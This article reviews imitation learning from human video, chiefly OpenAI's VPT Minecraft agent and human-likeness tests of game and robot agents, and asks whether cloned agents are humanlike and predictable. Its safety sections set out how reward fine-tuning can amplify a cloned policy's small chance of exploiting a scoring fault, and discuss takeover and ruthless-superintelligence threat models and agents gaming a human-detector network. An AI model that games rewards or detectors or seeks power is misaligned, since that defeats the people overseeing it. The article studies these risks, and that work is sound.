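# Whether AI agents trained on human video act like humans and can be predicted

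## Why copying people might make an agent humanlike and predictable

Imitation learning methods are machine-learning methods that teach a program to act by giving it records of people acting. The idea goes back at least to 1988, when Dean Pomerleau presented ALVINN, a neural network for steering a vehicle. Researchers now apply it to very large collections of video of people playing computer games, driving cars or doing household work.

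Some people who work on AI safety hope that training agents on human video will make them predictable as well as skilled. An agent that copies people should act like people, and people already have a rough idea of what to expect from one another. Such an agent might therefore be easier to live with and supervise than one that worked out its own way to get a high score. This hope rests on several separate claims, some of which are mathematical, while the rest are guesses about human observers and what the recordings contain.

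### Learning to act from recordings

A policy is the rule that determines how likely an agent is to take each action in each situation. Here, the policy is a neural network. At a yellow light, a driving policy might assign a 70% probability to braking and 30% to driving on.

Behavior cloning means training a model to predict the action a person took, given what the person had seen so far. A developer might feed the network a drive up to the yellow light and have it predict the driver's next pedal movement. For a recording of T steps, with observations o and actions a, training lowers the loss

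−Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ),

where π is the policy's probability for the action the person really took. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used this loss to train an agent for the building game Minecraft. Web video lacks keypresses, so they first trained an inverse dynamics model, which infers each action from the frames before and after it.

Because the loss is logarithmic, it favors a policy that matches how often people take each action over one that always picks the most common one. Suppose 70% of drivers brake at the light and 30% go on. A policy that assigns those probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. A policy that assigns braking a 99% probability has an average loss of 1.39, because it assigns only 1% to what 30% of drivers do.

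The gap between those two losses, 0.78, is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its formula is KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)], and swapping p and q changes the result. If people never swerve into oncoming traffic and a policy gives swerving a 1% chance, the divergence from people to policy is only 0.01, but the divergence from policy to people is infinite. Behavior cloning minimizes the divergence from people to policy, so it only lightly penalizes a policy for giving small probabilities to things people never do.

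After a policy has been pretrained by copying people, reinforcement fine-tuning trains it further, by trial and error, to increase a numerical reward. For example, a driving agent pretrained this way might practice in a simulator and earn a point for each kilometer it drives without a crash. Developers often add a KL penalty, a term that reduces the reward as the agent moves away from the pretrained policy.

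### The argument, and who has made it

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Behavior cloning pushes a policy toward giving each action the probability that people give it in the same situation.
2. In situations like the recorded ones, a policy that fits well therefore acts as one of the recorded people might have acted.
3. People have a lifetime of practice at anticipating other people.
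4. Most recorded conduct respects norms: most drivers stop at red lights, and most players leave other players' houses standing.
5. So the agent should be humanlike, mostly well behaved and easy for people to anticipate.

The mathematics covers only the first claim, which depends heavily on the restriction to "situations like the recorded ones." The claim about norms is true of some sets of recordings and false of others.

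An early, blunt version appeared on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk. *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019) proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and files, and recording what they typed. A program would learn the group's policy, and its developers would then freeze it and run many fast copies. The author hoped that enough copies could keep anyone from building a dangerous AI. The post argued for the plan's safety in a sentence or two, and most of the reasoning appeared in the long exchange in the comments.

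One commenter doubted that people are safe in extreme circumstances and argued that a program imitating them would soon face such circumstances. It might work out that it was an imitation, which never happened to anyone recorded in the house. The author replied that the test is what the recorded people would do if somebody called them in to choose, and that well-adjusted people would be unlikely to respond by ending the world. The author also sketched a version that hands the decision back to the humans whenever it predicts that it would learn much from their answer. The commenter also worried that a dangerous goal-seeking system might be built first, because it needs to model people only as closely as its goal requires, while an accurate copy must also reproduce human quirks that don't help with the task. The author agreed that this would have some effect but thought it would be small.

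Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the case more formally in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and few who did would accept human extinction. A program that did both would be a terrible imitation of any human, and the training selects for good imitators. Cohen and Hutter also rebut six counterarguments, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator taking over its behavior. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learners, which are trained to be competent regardless of how humanlike they are. Their claim is narrow, since an agent can fall well short of causing extinction and still baffle everyone around it. The claim also extrapolates, because no recording shows a person who suddenly had the power to rule everyone else, so no data show what a copy of such a person would do.

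In 2024, *Behavior Cloning for Alignment & Immortality* proposed the version closest to video, in which volunteers would wear body cameras during all their waking hours for years. A thousand volunteers recording 14 hours a day for five years would produce about 25 million hours of video, at an estimated cost under $2 million. A model would be trained to predict each person's next action from all of that person's earlier footage.

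The proposal's case for safety rests on the idea that a continuous record of what someone saw and then did narrows down the mental processes behind it more than text does, since very different processes could produce the same essay. The author expects a model trained on such a record to share some advantages of whole brain emulation, the hypothetical copying of a brain in software, above all that its values could be only about as bad as those of the person copied. The author admits that behavior constrains a model less than measurements of neurons would, and that the model might therefore go wrong in situations unlike the recorded ones, but guesses that so much video would force it to work much as a brain does. The case depends on that guess, and the proposal offers no experiment to test it. A chest camera also misses muscle movements and private thoughts, so somebody would have to infer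 the actions before a model could be trained to copy them.

Others have reached similar conclusions about language models, which learn mostly by predicting human text. In *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, Cole Wyeth adds that a faithful simulation of a person could run faster as computers improve and could itself do safety research. Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, agrees in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that imitators are not ruthless by default, because the people they imitate are not, but he doubts that this will last.

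All of these writers' arguments are about safety. They hardly discuss whether an onlooker could predict what a cloned agent will do next, although the everyday appeal of copying people depends on it.

### What counts as humanlike, and as predictable

An agent can be humanlike in some ways and not in others. In *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation on how game players differ in style, Lin (2025) bases human-likeness on three foundations: the limits of the body, the habits of mind that psychologists and economists study, and social and cultural consensus. Roughly, these correspond to moving like humans, choosing like them and following their norms. An agent may also share human goals, which is the hardest similarity to observe.

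A self-driving car's movement near a crosswalk is humanlike if it brakes with a human driver's delay and unevenness. Its choices are humanlike if it takes the routes and gaps in traffic that human drivers take. It follows human norms if it lets a waiting pedestrian go first. It could do all of this without sharing the human driver's goal. For example, a policy that slows for the painted stripes looks identical to one that slows for the pedestrian until a pedestrian steps out where there are no stripes. A later section describes a similar case in Minecraft.

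Of these resemblances, humanlike movement should appear earlier and be easier to learn than humanlike norms and goals. The behavior cloning loss is a sum over individual actions, nearly all of which are small movements. If a decision about someone else's property takes up one action in 10,000, it contributes only one term in 10,000 to the loss, so a policy can get it wrong while barely changing its average loss.

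Predictability also has three senses that should be kept separate. Statistical fit is how much probability a model gives to what people did in recordings it never trained on. Developers can compute it in minutes, but it measures how well the model predicts people. Anticipation by observers is how well people predict the agent, which a researcher can test by stopping a video and having a viewer guess what the agent will do next. The third sense is predictability out of distribution, in situations unlike the training data, where a good score on recordings guarantees little and a viewer's experience of people may mislead.

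Even in familiar situations, a crude machine can be more predictable than a perfect copy of a human. An observer who always guesses "brake" at the yellow light will be right about 70% of the time with a faithful copy of human drivers, and every time with a machine that always brakes. But the observer has to learn the machine's rule first, whereas predicting the copy takes no training because people already have a working sense of how drivers behave.

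### How small errors add up

Even a very accurate copy makes mistakes, and each mistake changes the situation it faces next, unlike a mistake in labeling photographs. If a driving agent trained to copy people drifts half a meter, it sees the road from an angle that careful drivers rarely see. It has fewer training examples from that angle, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too, a problem researchers call compounding error.

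The Minecraft agent acts 20 times a second, so it takes 12,000 actions in ten minutes of play. If each action had a 0.1% chance of taking the agent out of familiar situations, this would happen about 12 times in ten minutes, or once every 50 seconds. The chance of it never happening in that time would be about six in a million.

Depending on how well it recovers from those departures, an agent with the same accuracy can be humanlike nearly all the time or almost never. If it returns to familiar situations within a second each time, it takes about 240 of its 12,000 actions, or 2%, in unfamiliar ones. If it never recovers, its first departure comes 50 seconds in on average, and it takes the remaining 11,000 or so actions in unfamiliar situations.

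*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a copy can do than the expert it imitates. Let ε be the copy's error rate in the situations the expert meets, and let each action carry a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the copy's total penalty may exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why T is squared. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and an agent that never recovers is penalized on every remaining step. With 12,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 144,000 mistakes, which is more than the number of actions, so it guarantees nothing. To guarantee mistakes on fewer than 1% of actions, the error rate would have to be below about one in 1.2 million.

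The more favorable bound is uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. With u equal to 1, it gives 12 again. But ε must now be the error rate in the situations that the copy itself reaches. Ross and colleagues achieve this bound with an algorithm called DAgger. The copy acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the copy reached, and the copy is retrained with those answers added to the data. This isn't possible with old video, because the player who uploaded it isn't available to give the right actions.

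Two considerations make this problem less serious. First, people make mistakes too, so a large and varied collection of recordings will include many recoveries. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that plain behavior cloning largely avoids the problem when the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations and the expert corrects for disturbances. Second, model size matters as well as the amount of data. In the experiments of *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), errors grew strongly with task length, while earlier work on similar tasks had found little such growth with models that could represent the expert exactly. The paper concludes that a model's inability to fit the expert may be a more basic cause of this growth than a shortage of examples.

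How quickly errors compound also depends on the type of action. For separate choices such as keypresses, Simchowitz and colleagues report that error grows at most polynomially with the length of the task, and sometimes not at all. For continuous actions such as steering angles or joint movements, they prove that error can grow exponentially if the copy is a simple smooth policy, even in a system that settles by itself after a disturbance. More complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, did much better in their simulations. Other things equal, compounding error is therefore a bigger problem for cars and robots than for agents that press keys.

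### Three threats

Compounding error is a limit on copying itself. Three other things could remove the benefit even from an agent that copies well.

The first is reward training. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that, with a KL penalty of standard strength, the best possible policy multiplies the pretrained probability of each behavior by the exponential of its reward and then rescales. If people never perform an act and the pretrained policy gives it a probability of exactly zero, it stays at zero, but cloned policies seldom do this. Suppose a cloned player has a 1% chance of exploiting a fault in the scoring, and the exploit earns 5 points more than honest play. The exponential of 5 is about 148, so the exploit's probability rises from 1% to about 60% after rescaling.

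Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that the problem is worst in new situations. A careful imitator that has never seen anything like the current situation can't rule much out, so it gives some probability to actions that the humans it learned from would never take, and reward training can make those actions more likely. They prove that after a simple, unprecedented event, a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while keeping a small KL divergence from an ideal Bayesian imitator, however safe the humans were. More training data reduces the problem only extremely slowly. The theorem is about an idealized learner, but they also saw a mild version of the effect when they fine-tuned a language model.

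Superhuman skill could also make an agent less humanlike and harder to predict. An agent that outperforms every person must at some point do something no person would have done, and an observer can't predict that from knowledge of people. Byrnes expects that any system able to go far beyond human data will have to search for whatever achieves its aims, and that it will gradually lose the decency it copied from people as it does so. A commenter replied that people invent new things without becoming ruthless, so a good enough copy of people might do the same.

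Copying people may also produce thinking unlike theirs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), points out that predicting a person's errors takes more ability than making them, much as an actress who plays a clumsy man need not be clumsy. David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) suggests that an imitator might learn human planning without the human limits on how far ahead to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has to fit all of its data, which are full of human limits. Their reply is good where recordings are plentiful but weaker for situations that no recording covers.

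The last threat is bad examples, which undermine the claim that most recorded conduct respects norms. The cloning loss has no term for right and wrong, so if one player in fifty griefs (deliberately spoils the game for others), a faithful copy of the whole crowd will grief about as often. The griefing may also come in bursts, because the policy conditions on everything it has seen so far, including the results of its own actions. After it wrecks one house, the session looks like a griefer's, and it becomes more likely to wreck another. Baker and colleagues expected no direct harm from their Minecraft models, but they listed "emulating inappropriate behavior" among the harms to assess as the method spreads to other domains.

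## A Minecraft agent trained on 70,000 hours of human play

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI built a Minecraft agent using a method called Video PreTraining (VPT). It is a useful first case because they tested it after it had learned to copy people and before it had received any reward, so everything it did at that stage came from the recordings of human play.

Minecraft is a game with no set goal, played in a world made of blocks. In survival mode, which Baker and colleagues chose, players start with nothing and have to find food, deal with monsters and make their own tools. They make the tools in a fairly fixed order. They hit trees to get logs, turn the logs into planks, and use the planks to make a crafting table. They need the table to make a wooden pickaxe, which can dig the stone for a better one. The agent played with a mouse and keyboard as people do, so getting a single log took 60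 attack actions in a row.

### How to label eight years of video

Baker and colleagues made up for the missing keypresses in web video in four steps.

1. They hired players on the freelancing site Upwork for $20 an hour and recorded their screens, keys and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings.
2. They trained an inverse dynamics model on the recordings. On contractor play that it had not trained on, it got 90.6% of keypresses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement.
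3. They searched the web with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. Workers sorted 8,800 still images by whether they showed survival mode and whether a logo or the player's face covered part of the screen. A classifier trained on those images cut the collection to about 70,000 hours, or eight years of nonstop play.
4. The inverse dynamics model guessed the actions in all 70,000 hours. A second network, with 0.5 billion adjustable parameters, then learned by behavior cloning to predict those guesses from past frames alone. This took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

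The second step needs relatively little data because the inverse dynamics model can use later frames. If the inventory window opens in the next frame, the player has just pressed E. A policy has to predict that keypress before the window opens, which requires inferring what the player intends to do. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as behavior cloning.

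Still, the agent learned from a model's estimates of what people did, and nobody can check those estimates on the web videos because they have no recorded keys. *Pixels to Keys* (2026), which studies the same labeling problem in other games, explains why some errors are unavoidable. A camera can keep moving after the player lets go of the controls, and different actions can look the same on screen.

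An error of the second kind hardly matters to someone watching the agent, since the wrong key would have looked the same. Other errors could make an agent less humanlike. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a general computer-use agent that the company built by labeling 11 million hours of screen recordings in much the same way. One kind of labeling model the company tried made typos extremely often, and an agent trained on its labels would have learned typing mistakes that no person had made. The company chose a better model, but its agent still learned typing more slowly from machine-labeled video than from contractors' real keystrokes, which the company attributes to noise in the labels.

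Better labels soon stopped improving the agent's crafting. When Baker and colleagues trained inverse dynamics models on different amounts of contractor play, the resulting agents' crafting rates leveled off at about 100 hours of play, which cost $2,000. Crafting rates are a coarse test of whether an agent acts like a human, though, because an agent could make many planks while moving the mouse in ways no human would.

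### What it did without a reward

Baker and colleagues ran the pretrained policy in 2,500 one-hour games. It chopped down trees, made planks from the logs and sometimes made a crafting table from the planks. It swam, crossed rough ground, hunted animals, killed zombies at night, and ate berries and mushrooms. It picked flowers and made dyes from them. It found villages and took rare items from their chests. It also did what players call pillar jumping, which means jumping repeatedly and placing a block underfoot each time to rise on a growing column.

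In its announcement, OpenAI describes swimming, hunting and eating as complex skills that "humans often do in the game" and pillar jumping as a common behavior. The announcement mentions searching villages only for a later version, which was trained further on house building. Baker and colleagues report that the pretrained policy also searched villages, and that the later version raided them more often.

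The agent learned all of this from people, its only source. But much of it would look the same in any agent that had learned to survive, so it is weak evidence that the agent picked up human habits. Better evidence would be something people tend to do that the game doesn't require.

| Behavior | Does the game demand it? | Evidence of a human habit |
|---|---|---|
| Making planks and a crafting table | Yes, for nearly all tools | Weak |
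| Hunting and eating | Yes, to avoid starving | Weak |
| Swimming and crossing rough ground | Yes, to get around | Weak |
| Killing zombies | Partly, since a player can also hide | Weak |
| Pillar jumping | No, there are other ways to climb | Moderate |
| Searching village chests | No, but the items are useful | Moderate |
| Making dyes from flowers | No, dyes are mainly for decoration | Fairly strong |

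Making dyes is the best evidence on the list that the agent acts like a human, because an agent trained only to survive would have little reason to make them. Pillar jumping is harder to judge. Players learn it from one another, but it is also a quick way up, so an agent might discover it without human examples. Baker and colleagues don't report how often humans do either, so it isn't clear whether the agent did them about as often as people do.

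How an agent gets an item can reveal more than whether it gets it. Baker and colleagues also trained an agent from scratch, with rewards and no human video. It never learned to collect logs reliably, but it occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves, a slow method that requires no logs or planks. The pretrained policy crafted its sticks, as players normally do. Someone who knew Minecraft players but had never seen either agent would have had a much better chance of guessing what the pretrained one was doing.

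Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) mention another possible habit in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising AI behavior co-written by Jeff Clune of the VPT team. They write that human strategies generally allow for long-term goals, such as by not leaving behind a crafting table that the player will need later. A model that copies human play might pick up this habit without representing the goal behind it. The published counts for the pretrained policy cover items collected and crafted, so we can't tell from them how often it took its table along.

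Baker and colleagues further trained a smaller version of the agent on about 17,000 hours of video with captions of the spoken commentary, so that they could give it written instructions. "I'm going to explore" made it travel farther, and "I'm going to collect seeds" made it collect more seeds. Instructions about crafting had no significant effect. When the agent had the materials for a stone pickaxe and was told to make a wooden one, it often made the stone one anyway.

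Baker and colleagues think the agent crafted what players would usually craft next with those materials. If so, an experienced player could have predicted its crafting better by ignoring the instruction and asking what other players would do. But the experiment can't fully separate human habit from the logic of the game, because a stone pickaxe is better than a wooden one and nearly every player who can make the stone one does.

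### Too few crafting tables, and then too many

The pretrained policy made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play and never made wooden tools, while the contractors averaged 5.44 tables per hour. A proficient player can make the first table in about 50 seconds.

Some of this gap may come from the comparison, because the agent copied web players at every stage of the game, including people who had made their table long before and had moved on to other tasks. To test the effect of narrower examples, Baker and colleagues trained the agent further, by behavior cloning, on two smaller collections. The first was about 3,000 hours from the opening minutes of web videos whose descriptions suggested a new game, and it multiplied the number of crafting tables by 2.5. The second was about 420 hours of play by contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house. It multiplied the number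 by 213, and the agent began to make wooden and stone tools.

Multiplying 0.19 by 213 gives about 40 tables an hour, more than seven times the contractors' rate. A player doesn't need that many, because one table is enough for a long time and can be picked up and carried. A likely explanation is that the house-building recordings showed at most the first 20 minutes of a game, while the test lasted an hour. Standard Intelligence puts the VPT agent's context at six seconds of video. With such a short context, an agent trained only on openings may keep acting as if the game had just started. Each table might look human in a short clip, and only someone who watched the whole hour would notice the repetition.

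### Standing still

People playing Minecraft pressed no key and didn't move the mouse in 35% of their recorded actions. They might have been waiting for something in the game to finish, pausing between actions or fetching a glass of water. Early versions of the agent did nothing far more often, in many cases for more than 95% of their actions.

This looks like the compounding error described in the previous section. When a player in the recordings stands still, the screen barely changes, and the player usually stays still in the next moment too. People start moving again for reasons the video doesn't show, such as coming back from getting a glass of water. An agent that sees only the screen doesn't have these cues, and each idle action makes its recent past look more like a long break.

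Baker and colleagues dealt with the problem by deleting idle frames from the training video, which raised all the crafting rates. They trained their largest model on video with every idle frame removed. Later tests suggested that removing only runs of three or more idle frames would have been slightly better, but they lacked the resources to repeat all the experiments.

The fix made the agent more capable but, in one respect, less like a human player. People spend about a third of their time in the game doing nothing, and the largest model had no examples of this in its training data. A person watching might well find such an agent restless. The original problem of doing nothing too often also occurs outside Minecraft. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) found it in an agent trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. They kept only stretches of video in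 which the player was doing something at least half the time, which left 55% of the data.

### Key combinations that no person uses

Another cause of the idleness was that the first versions predicted each key separately, as if a player's key presses were independent of one another.

Baker and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example. Suppose that in some situation half of all players move forward and attack, and the other half move left and drop the item they are holding. Each of the four keys is then pressed half the time. A model that predicts each key separately can get all four probabilities exactly right, but it will press the keys independently, so each of the 16 possible combinations has a probability of 1/16. People use only two of these combinations, so seven times out of eight the agent does something that none of the players did. It may walk forward while dropping its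 pickaxe, press all four keys at once, or press nothing.

That last outcome can make an agent stand still even if it has never seen anyone do so. When Baker and colleagues trained on video with no idle frames, the version that chose each key separately still took no action much more often than a version that chose keys together.

Choosing keys together means treating each combination as a single option. With 20 keys and 121 mouse movements, there would be more than 120 million options, far too many for the network's final layer. Baker and colleagues excluded pairs that cancel out, such as forward and back, and made mouse direction a separate choice. That left 8,641 options (they print 8,461, but their formula gives 8,641). The agent could now learn that people who move left in that situation also drop their item. It still chose mouse direction separately from the keys, so some unnatural pairings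 remained possible.

Later systems avoid the problem by predicting inputs one at a time, so each prediction can depend on the earlier ones. *Pixels to Play* (2025), which describes an agent for several 3D games, uses this approach, as does Standard Intelligence.

Baker and colleagues found that the two versions of their agent collected and crafted fairly similar numbers of items, even though the change between them plainly affected how closely the agent's actions matched people's.

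### Which humans it copied

The human play came from people who recorded their games and posted the videos online. The search terms favored beginners' guides, tutorials and first episodes of a series, and people probably play more tidily when recording a guide than when playing alone. The filter removed footage with a channel logo or the player's face in the corner, which must have excluded many popular streamers. Videos with "multiplayer" in the title or description were also excluded, so the agent had few chances to learn how players treat one another.

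The contractors were a different group, and nobody watched them play for entertainment. Baker and colleagues picked the first ten at random from those who answered an advertisement that did not require Minecraft experience, then added more applicants and some referrals. They told the contractors to play as they normally would, and later gave some of them set tasks such as chopping wood.

The difference between the groups showed up during training. Over 30 passes through the web video, the model kept getting better at predicting unseen web play, as measured by its loss. But after the seventh pass, its loss on the contractors' play began to rise, which means it was becoming a worse copy of them.

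Baker and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the contractors may have played differently from web players, or their video may have looked different, since web players choose their own graphics settings. Two results make them lean toward the second explanation. First, the smallest of their three models, with 71 million parameters, was the worst at predicting web players but the best at predicting contractors. It also played best in the test game, which ran on the same software as the contractors' recordings. Second, after a few steps of extra training on the house-building videos, all three models predicted the contractors much better, and the largest became the best at it.

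The quick recovery suggests that the large model mainly needed to adjust to the picture. But the house-building videos came from contractors using the same software, so the model could also have been learning their style of play. A cleaner test would have web-style players and contractors play on identical screens.

The contractors probably influenced the agent in any case. The inverse dynamics model learned only from them, so when a web video didn't make clear what the player had pressed, the model would tend to predict whatever contractors usually pressed. The agent's behavior is therefore a blend of the two groups' behavior, in proportions that nobody has worked out.

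Newer agents raise the same question about whom they copy. Magne and colleagues trained *NitroGen* on videos from 818 people that show the player's controller inputs on screen, so the inputs didn't have to be guessed. The software that displays them was originally used mainly by speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible. Ordinary players now use it too, but people who choose to show their button presses are not typical. Although the collection deliberately mixes casual and competitive play, an average over 818 enthusiasts could still be a poor guide to what an ordinary player will do.

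### Skill was what they measured

Baker and colleagues judged their agent by its loss, the items it collected and crafted, and, after reward training, how often it obtained particular items. They did not measure how human-like it was, and they didn't ask viewers to tell it from a person or guess what it would do next. They describe later versions as reaching "human-level" performance, meaning that the agent succeeded about as often as people did, but it could do that while playing in a way no person would.

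The loss comes closest to measuring human-likeness, but it covers only one action at a time, following a real person's play. It doesn't measure how the agent behaves when it is following its own earlier actions, which is when the early versions got stuck standing still. Baker and colleagues also found that the loss didn't reliably predict how well the agent played.

One direct way to measure human-likeness is to test whether a machine can tell bots from humans. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, trained a neural network to do this using data from a tactical video game. The worse such a network does, the more humanlike the bots are, at least in the behavior the data cover. The same test would suit the Minecraft agent, and 40 crafting tables an hour would be easy to detect. OpenAI has released the agent, the game environment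 and the contractors' recordings, so other researchers can run the test.

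## Tests of whether game agents look human to people

In 2022, a competition called MineRL BASALT had human judges evaluate agents on four Minecraft tasks that no simple formula can score: finding a cave, building a waterfall and taking a picture of it, penning two farm animals beside a village house, and building a new house in the style of the village. Teams could start from VPT, the pretrained Minecraft agent OpenAI published that year, and train it further on recordings of people doing the tasks.

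### Minecraft players side by side

*BEDD*, by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, describes the judging and publishes the judges' answers. The judges were 65 online workers who had passed a quiz on Minecraft. In each of 3,049 comparisons, a judge watched videos of two players attempting the same task from the same starting point, picked the one who did it better and explained the choice. There were 17 players: agents from 13 teams, a baseline agent from the organizers, an agent that acted at random, and two expert human players who co-wrote the paper.

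| Player | Score | How it played |
|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | Expert person |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | Expert person |
| GoUp | 0.73 | VPT for moving around, hand-written scripts for building |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | Repeated human actions from similar recorded moments |
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | VPT with more behavior cloning on the four tasks |
| Random | −1.35 | Random actions |

The scores are based on which player the judges chose as better, so they measure skill. Zero is the average for all 17 players, and one point is roughly one standard deviation.

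In *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report that the winning team, GoUp, used VPT to move around. The team used image-recognition models to find caves, animals or flat ground, and then scripts to place the blocks for pillars, walls and doors. GoUp's lead owes a lot to programming, so it is poor evidence about the value of copying people.

UniTeam's agent searched the human recordings for the moment most like its own situation and copied what the person did next, for up to 128 steps (about six seconds), before searching again. All of its actions were copied from people, yet it scored two points below the weaker human. One likely reason is that consecutive stretches came from different people doing different things, so the agent's play didn't follow a consistent plan.

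The judges also answered a separate question about which player seemed more humanlike, "rather than a bot or computer player." *BEDD* shows these answers only as bars in a chart of six players, and neither the paper nor its supplement gives the numbers. The paper does report that no learned agent beat the humans on any question, and that GoUp's agent made waterfalls at a rate closer to the humans' but struggled on every other question about that task, including the one on human-likeness. The six players in the chart were compared with one another only 394 times. If the chart uses only those comparisons, each bar is based on about 33 judgments.

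The judges' individual answers are public, so anyone could calculate the missing percentages. But the percentages would be hard to interpret, because the same judges had just decided which player was better. One judge complained that a player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot," but a human who did nothing might have drawn the same complaint. Both human players were experts, so the comparison can't separate looking human from playing well, though adding some human beginners would have helped.

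### Walking to a target

Researchers at Microsoft and the game studio Ninja Theory reduced the influence of skill by choosing an easier task. The player only has to walk a character across the map of a combat game to one of 16 places. The agents in these studies learned by trial and error, not from video of people. They received a reward for approaching and reaching the target, a small penalty for each step and a larger one for dying.

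In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) showed 60 employees pairs of videos and asked which was more likely to show a human. The test is named after Alan Turing's proposal that a judge question a person and a machine and try to tell them apart. Guessing would be right half the time. The employees were right 84% of the time when the agent was a "hybrid" one, which received a coarse depth image, and 77% of the time when it was a "symbolic" one, which received only a few numbers, such as the distance to the target.

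By that measure the symbolic agent looked slightly more human, but when judges compared the two agents directly, they usually chose the hybrid. They chose the hybrid 78% of the time if their other trials compared it with people, and 62% of the time if their other trials compared the symbolic agent with people. A human-likeness rating therefore depends partly on the other videos in the survey.

In a later study, *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) tried to build an agent that would pass as human. They noticed that the two earlier agents swung the camera around, ran into walls and sometimes moved too slowly, so they added a penalty to the reward for each fault and allowed finer turns. All three agents took about 12 seconds to reach the target, so people couldn't pick any of them out by differences in skill.

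The median judge was right in 83% of trials with each of the earlier agents but in only 50% of trials with the new one. So an agent can look human without copying anyone, if its designers identify the behaviors that make it look artificial and penalize them.

The evidence for this pass is weaker than the number of judges suggests, because all 92 saw the same six pairs of videos, and so the result rests on six short clips of the agent. Each judge's score was also a whole number out of six, so a median of exactly three could hide a modest ability to tell the agent from a human.

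The judges' reasons are more informative than the fact that the agent passed. Milani and colleagues sorted 395 written explanations by the cues they mentioned. The most common cues were smooth movement, responsiveness to the surroundings and an apparent goal. Judges disagreed about whether a given cue indicated a human or a machine. Those who were usually right tended to call smooth movement human, while the others more often mentioned it when describing the player they thought was a machine, perhaps because they expected machines to move perfectly. One judge thought a player that bumped into a wall was a person who had briefly looked away. Zuniga, Milani and colleagues (2022) had also studied judges' reasons in *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation*, focusing on an agent that had passed.

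Judges' confidence also didn't reflect their accuracy. They reported the same uncertainty about the symbolic agent, which they usually identified, as about the new agent, which they couldn't tell from a person. Experience with games made no detectable difference. Milani and colleagues suspect this is because the test involved walking, which is familiar to everybody, and that experience would matter in a full game.

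Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the judging. Devlin and colleagues trained six kinds of neural network to tell people from agents, much as Świechowski and Ślęzak later did with a tactical game. The best were right 85% of the time, but none reliably matched people's judgments of which of two agents looked more human. Devlin and colleagues advise against rewarding an agent for getting such a network to classify it as human, since the agent could learn to exploit the network's weaknesses instead of acting more like a person.

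For board games, a common alternative is to count how often a program picks the same move as a person. *CogniPlay* (2025), which proposes a humanlike player for many games, warns that a model trained on human games can score well on this measure but still generalize badly. The paper describes tests with human observers as effective for judging specific behaviors.

### Human movements, chosen for reward

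In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) limited a reward-trained agent to movements learned from people, instead of listing faults by hand as the navigation researchers did. Their agents control a simulated robot hand that opens a door, hammers a nail, twirls a pen or moves a ball. They had 25 recordings of a person operating the hand for each task.

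The method, macro action quantization (MAQ), first uses a neural network to compress short stretches of the human recordings, typically nine actions long, into a small list of standard movements. The agent then learns by trial and error which movement to choose in each situation, and the network adapts that movement to the hand's current position.

A MAQ agent can't act outside its list, however large the reward, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a KL penalty. But the list only constrains nine actions at a time, and the reward determines how the agent combines these short sequences. The agent could therefore carry out a plan that no person would follow, even if each movement looked human.

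Nineteen people watched an agent and a person side by side and tried to pick the person. A perfect copy would fool them half the time. Guo and colleagues compared several agents, including these three:

- An agent trained only by behavior cloning fooled the judges 24% of the time. It completed the tasks in only 11% of attempts.
- An agent trained with RLPD, a method that combines recordings with trial and error, also fooled them 24% of the time. It completed 68% of attempts, but it opened the door by pressing the handle with the back of its hand, which several judges found odd.
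- The same method restricted to human movements fooled them 39% of the time and completed 52% of attempts.

The hand trained with copying plus reward looked more human than the one trained with copying alone, probably because a hand that drops the ball doesn't look like a person doing the task. This is weak evidence about VPT, which had far more human play to copy. The cloned hand had about 22 recordings per task and might have failed less often with more.

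*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) added a second, finer list of movements. Its best agent fooled 22 judges 43% of the time, against 37% for the earlier method in the same survey, and completed 61% of attempts. If the survey divided its trials evenly among the ten agents, each agent had about 53, and the difference between the two methods is about three judgments. Luqman and colleagues acknowledge that more judges and formal significance tests would strengthen the findings.

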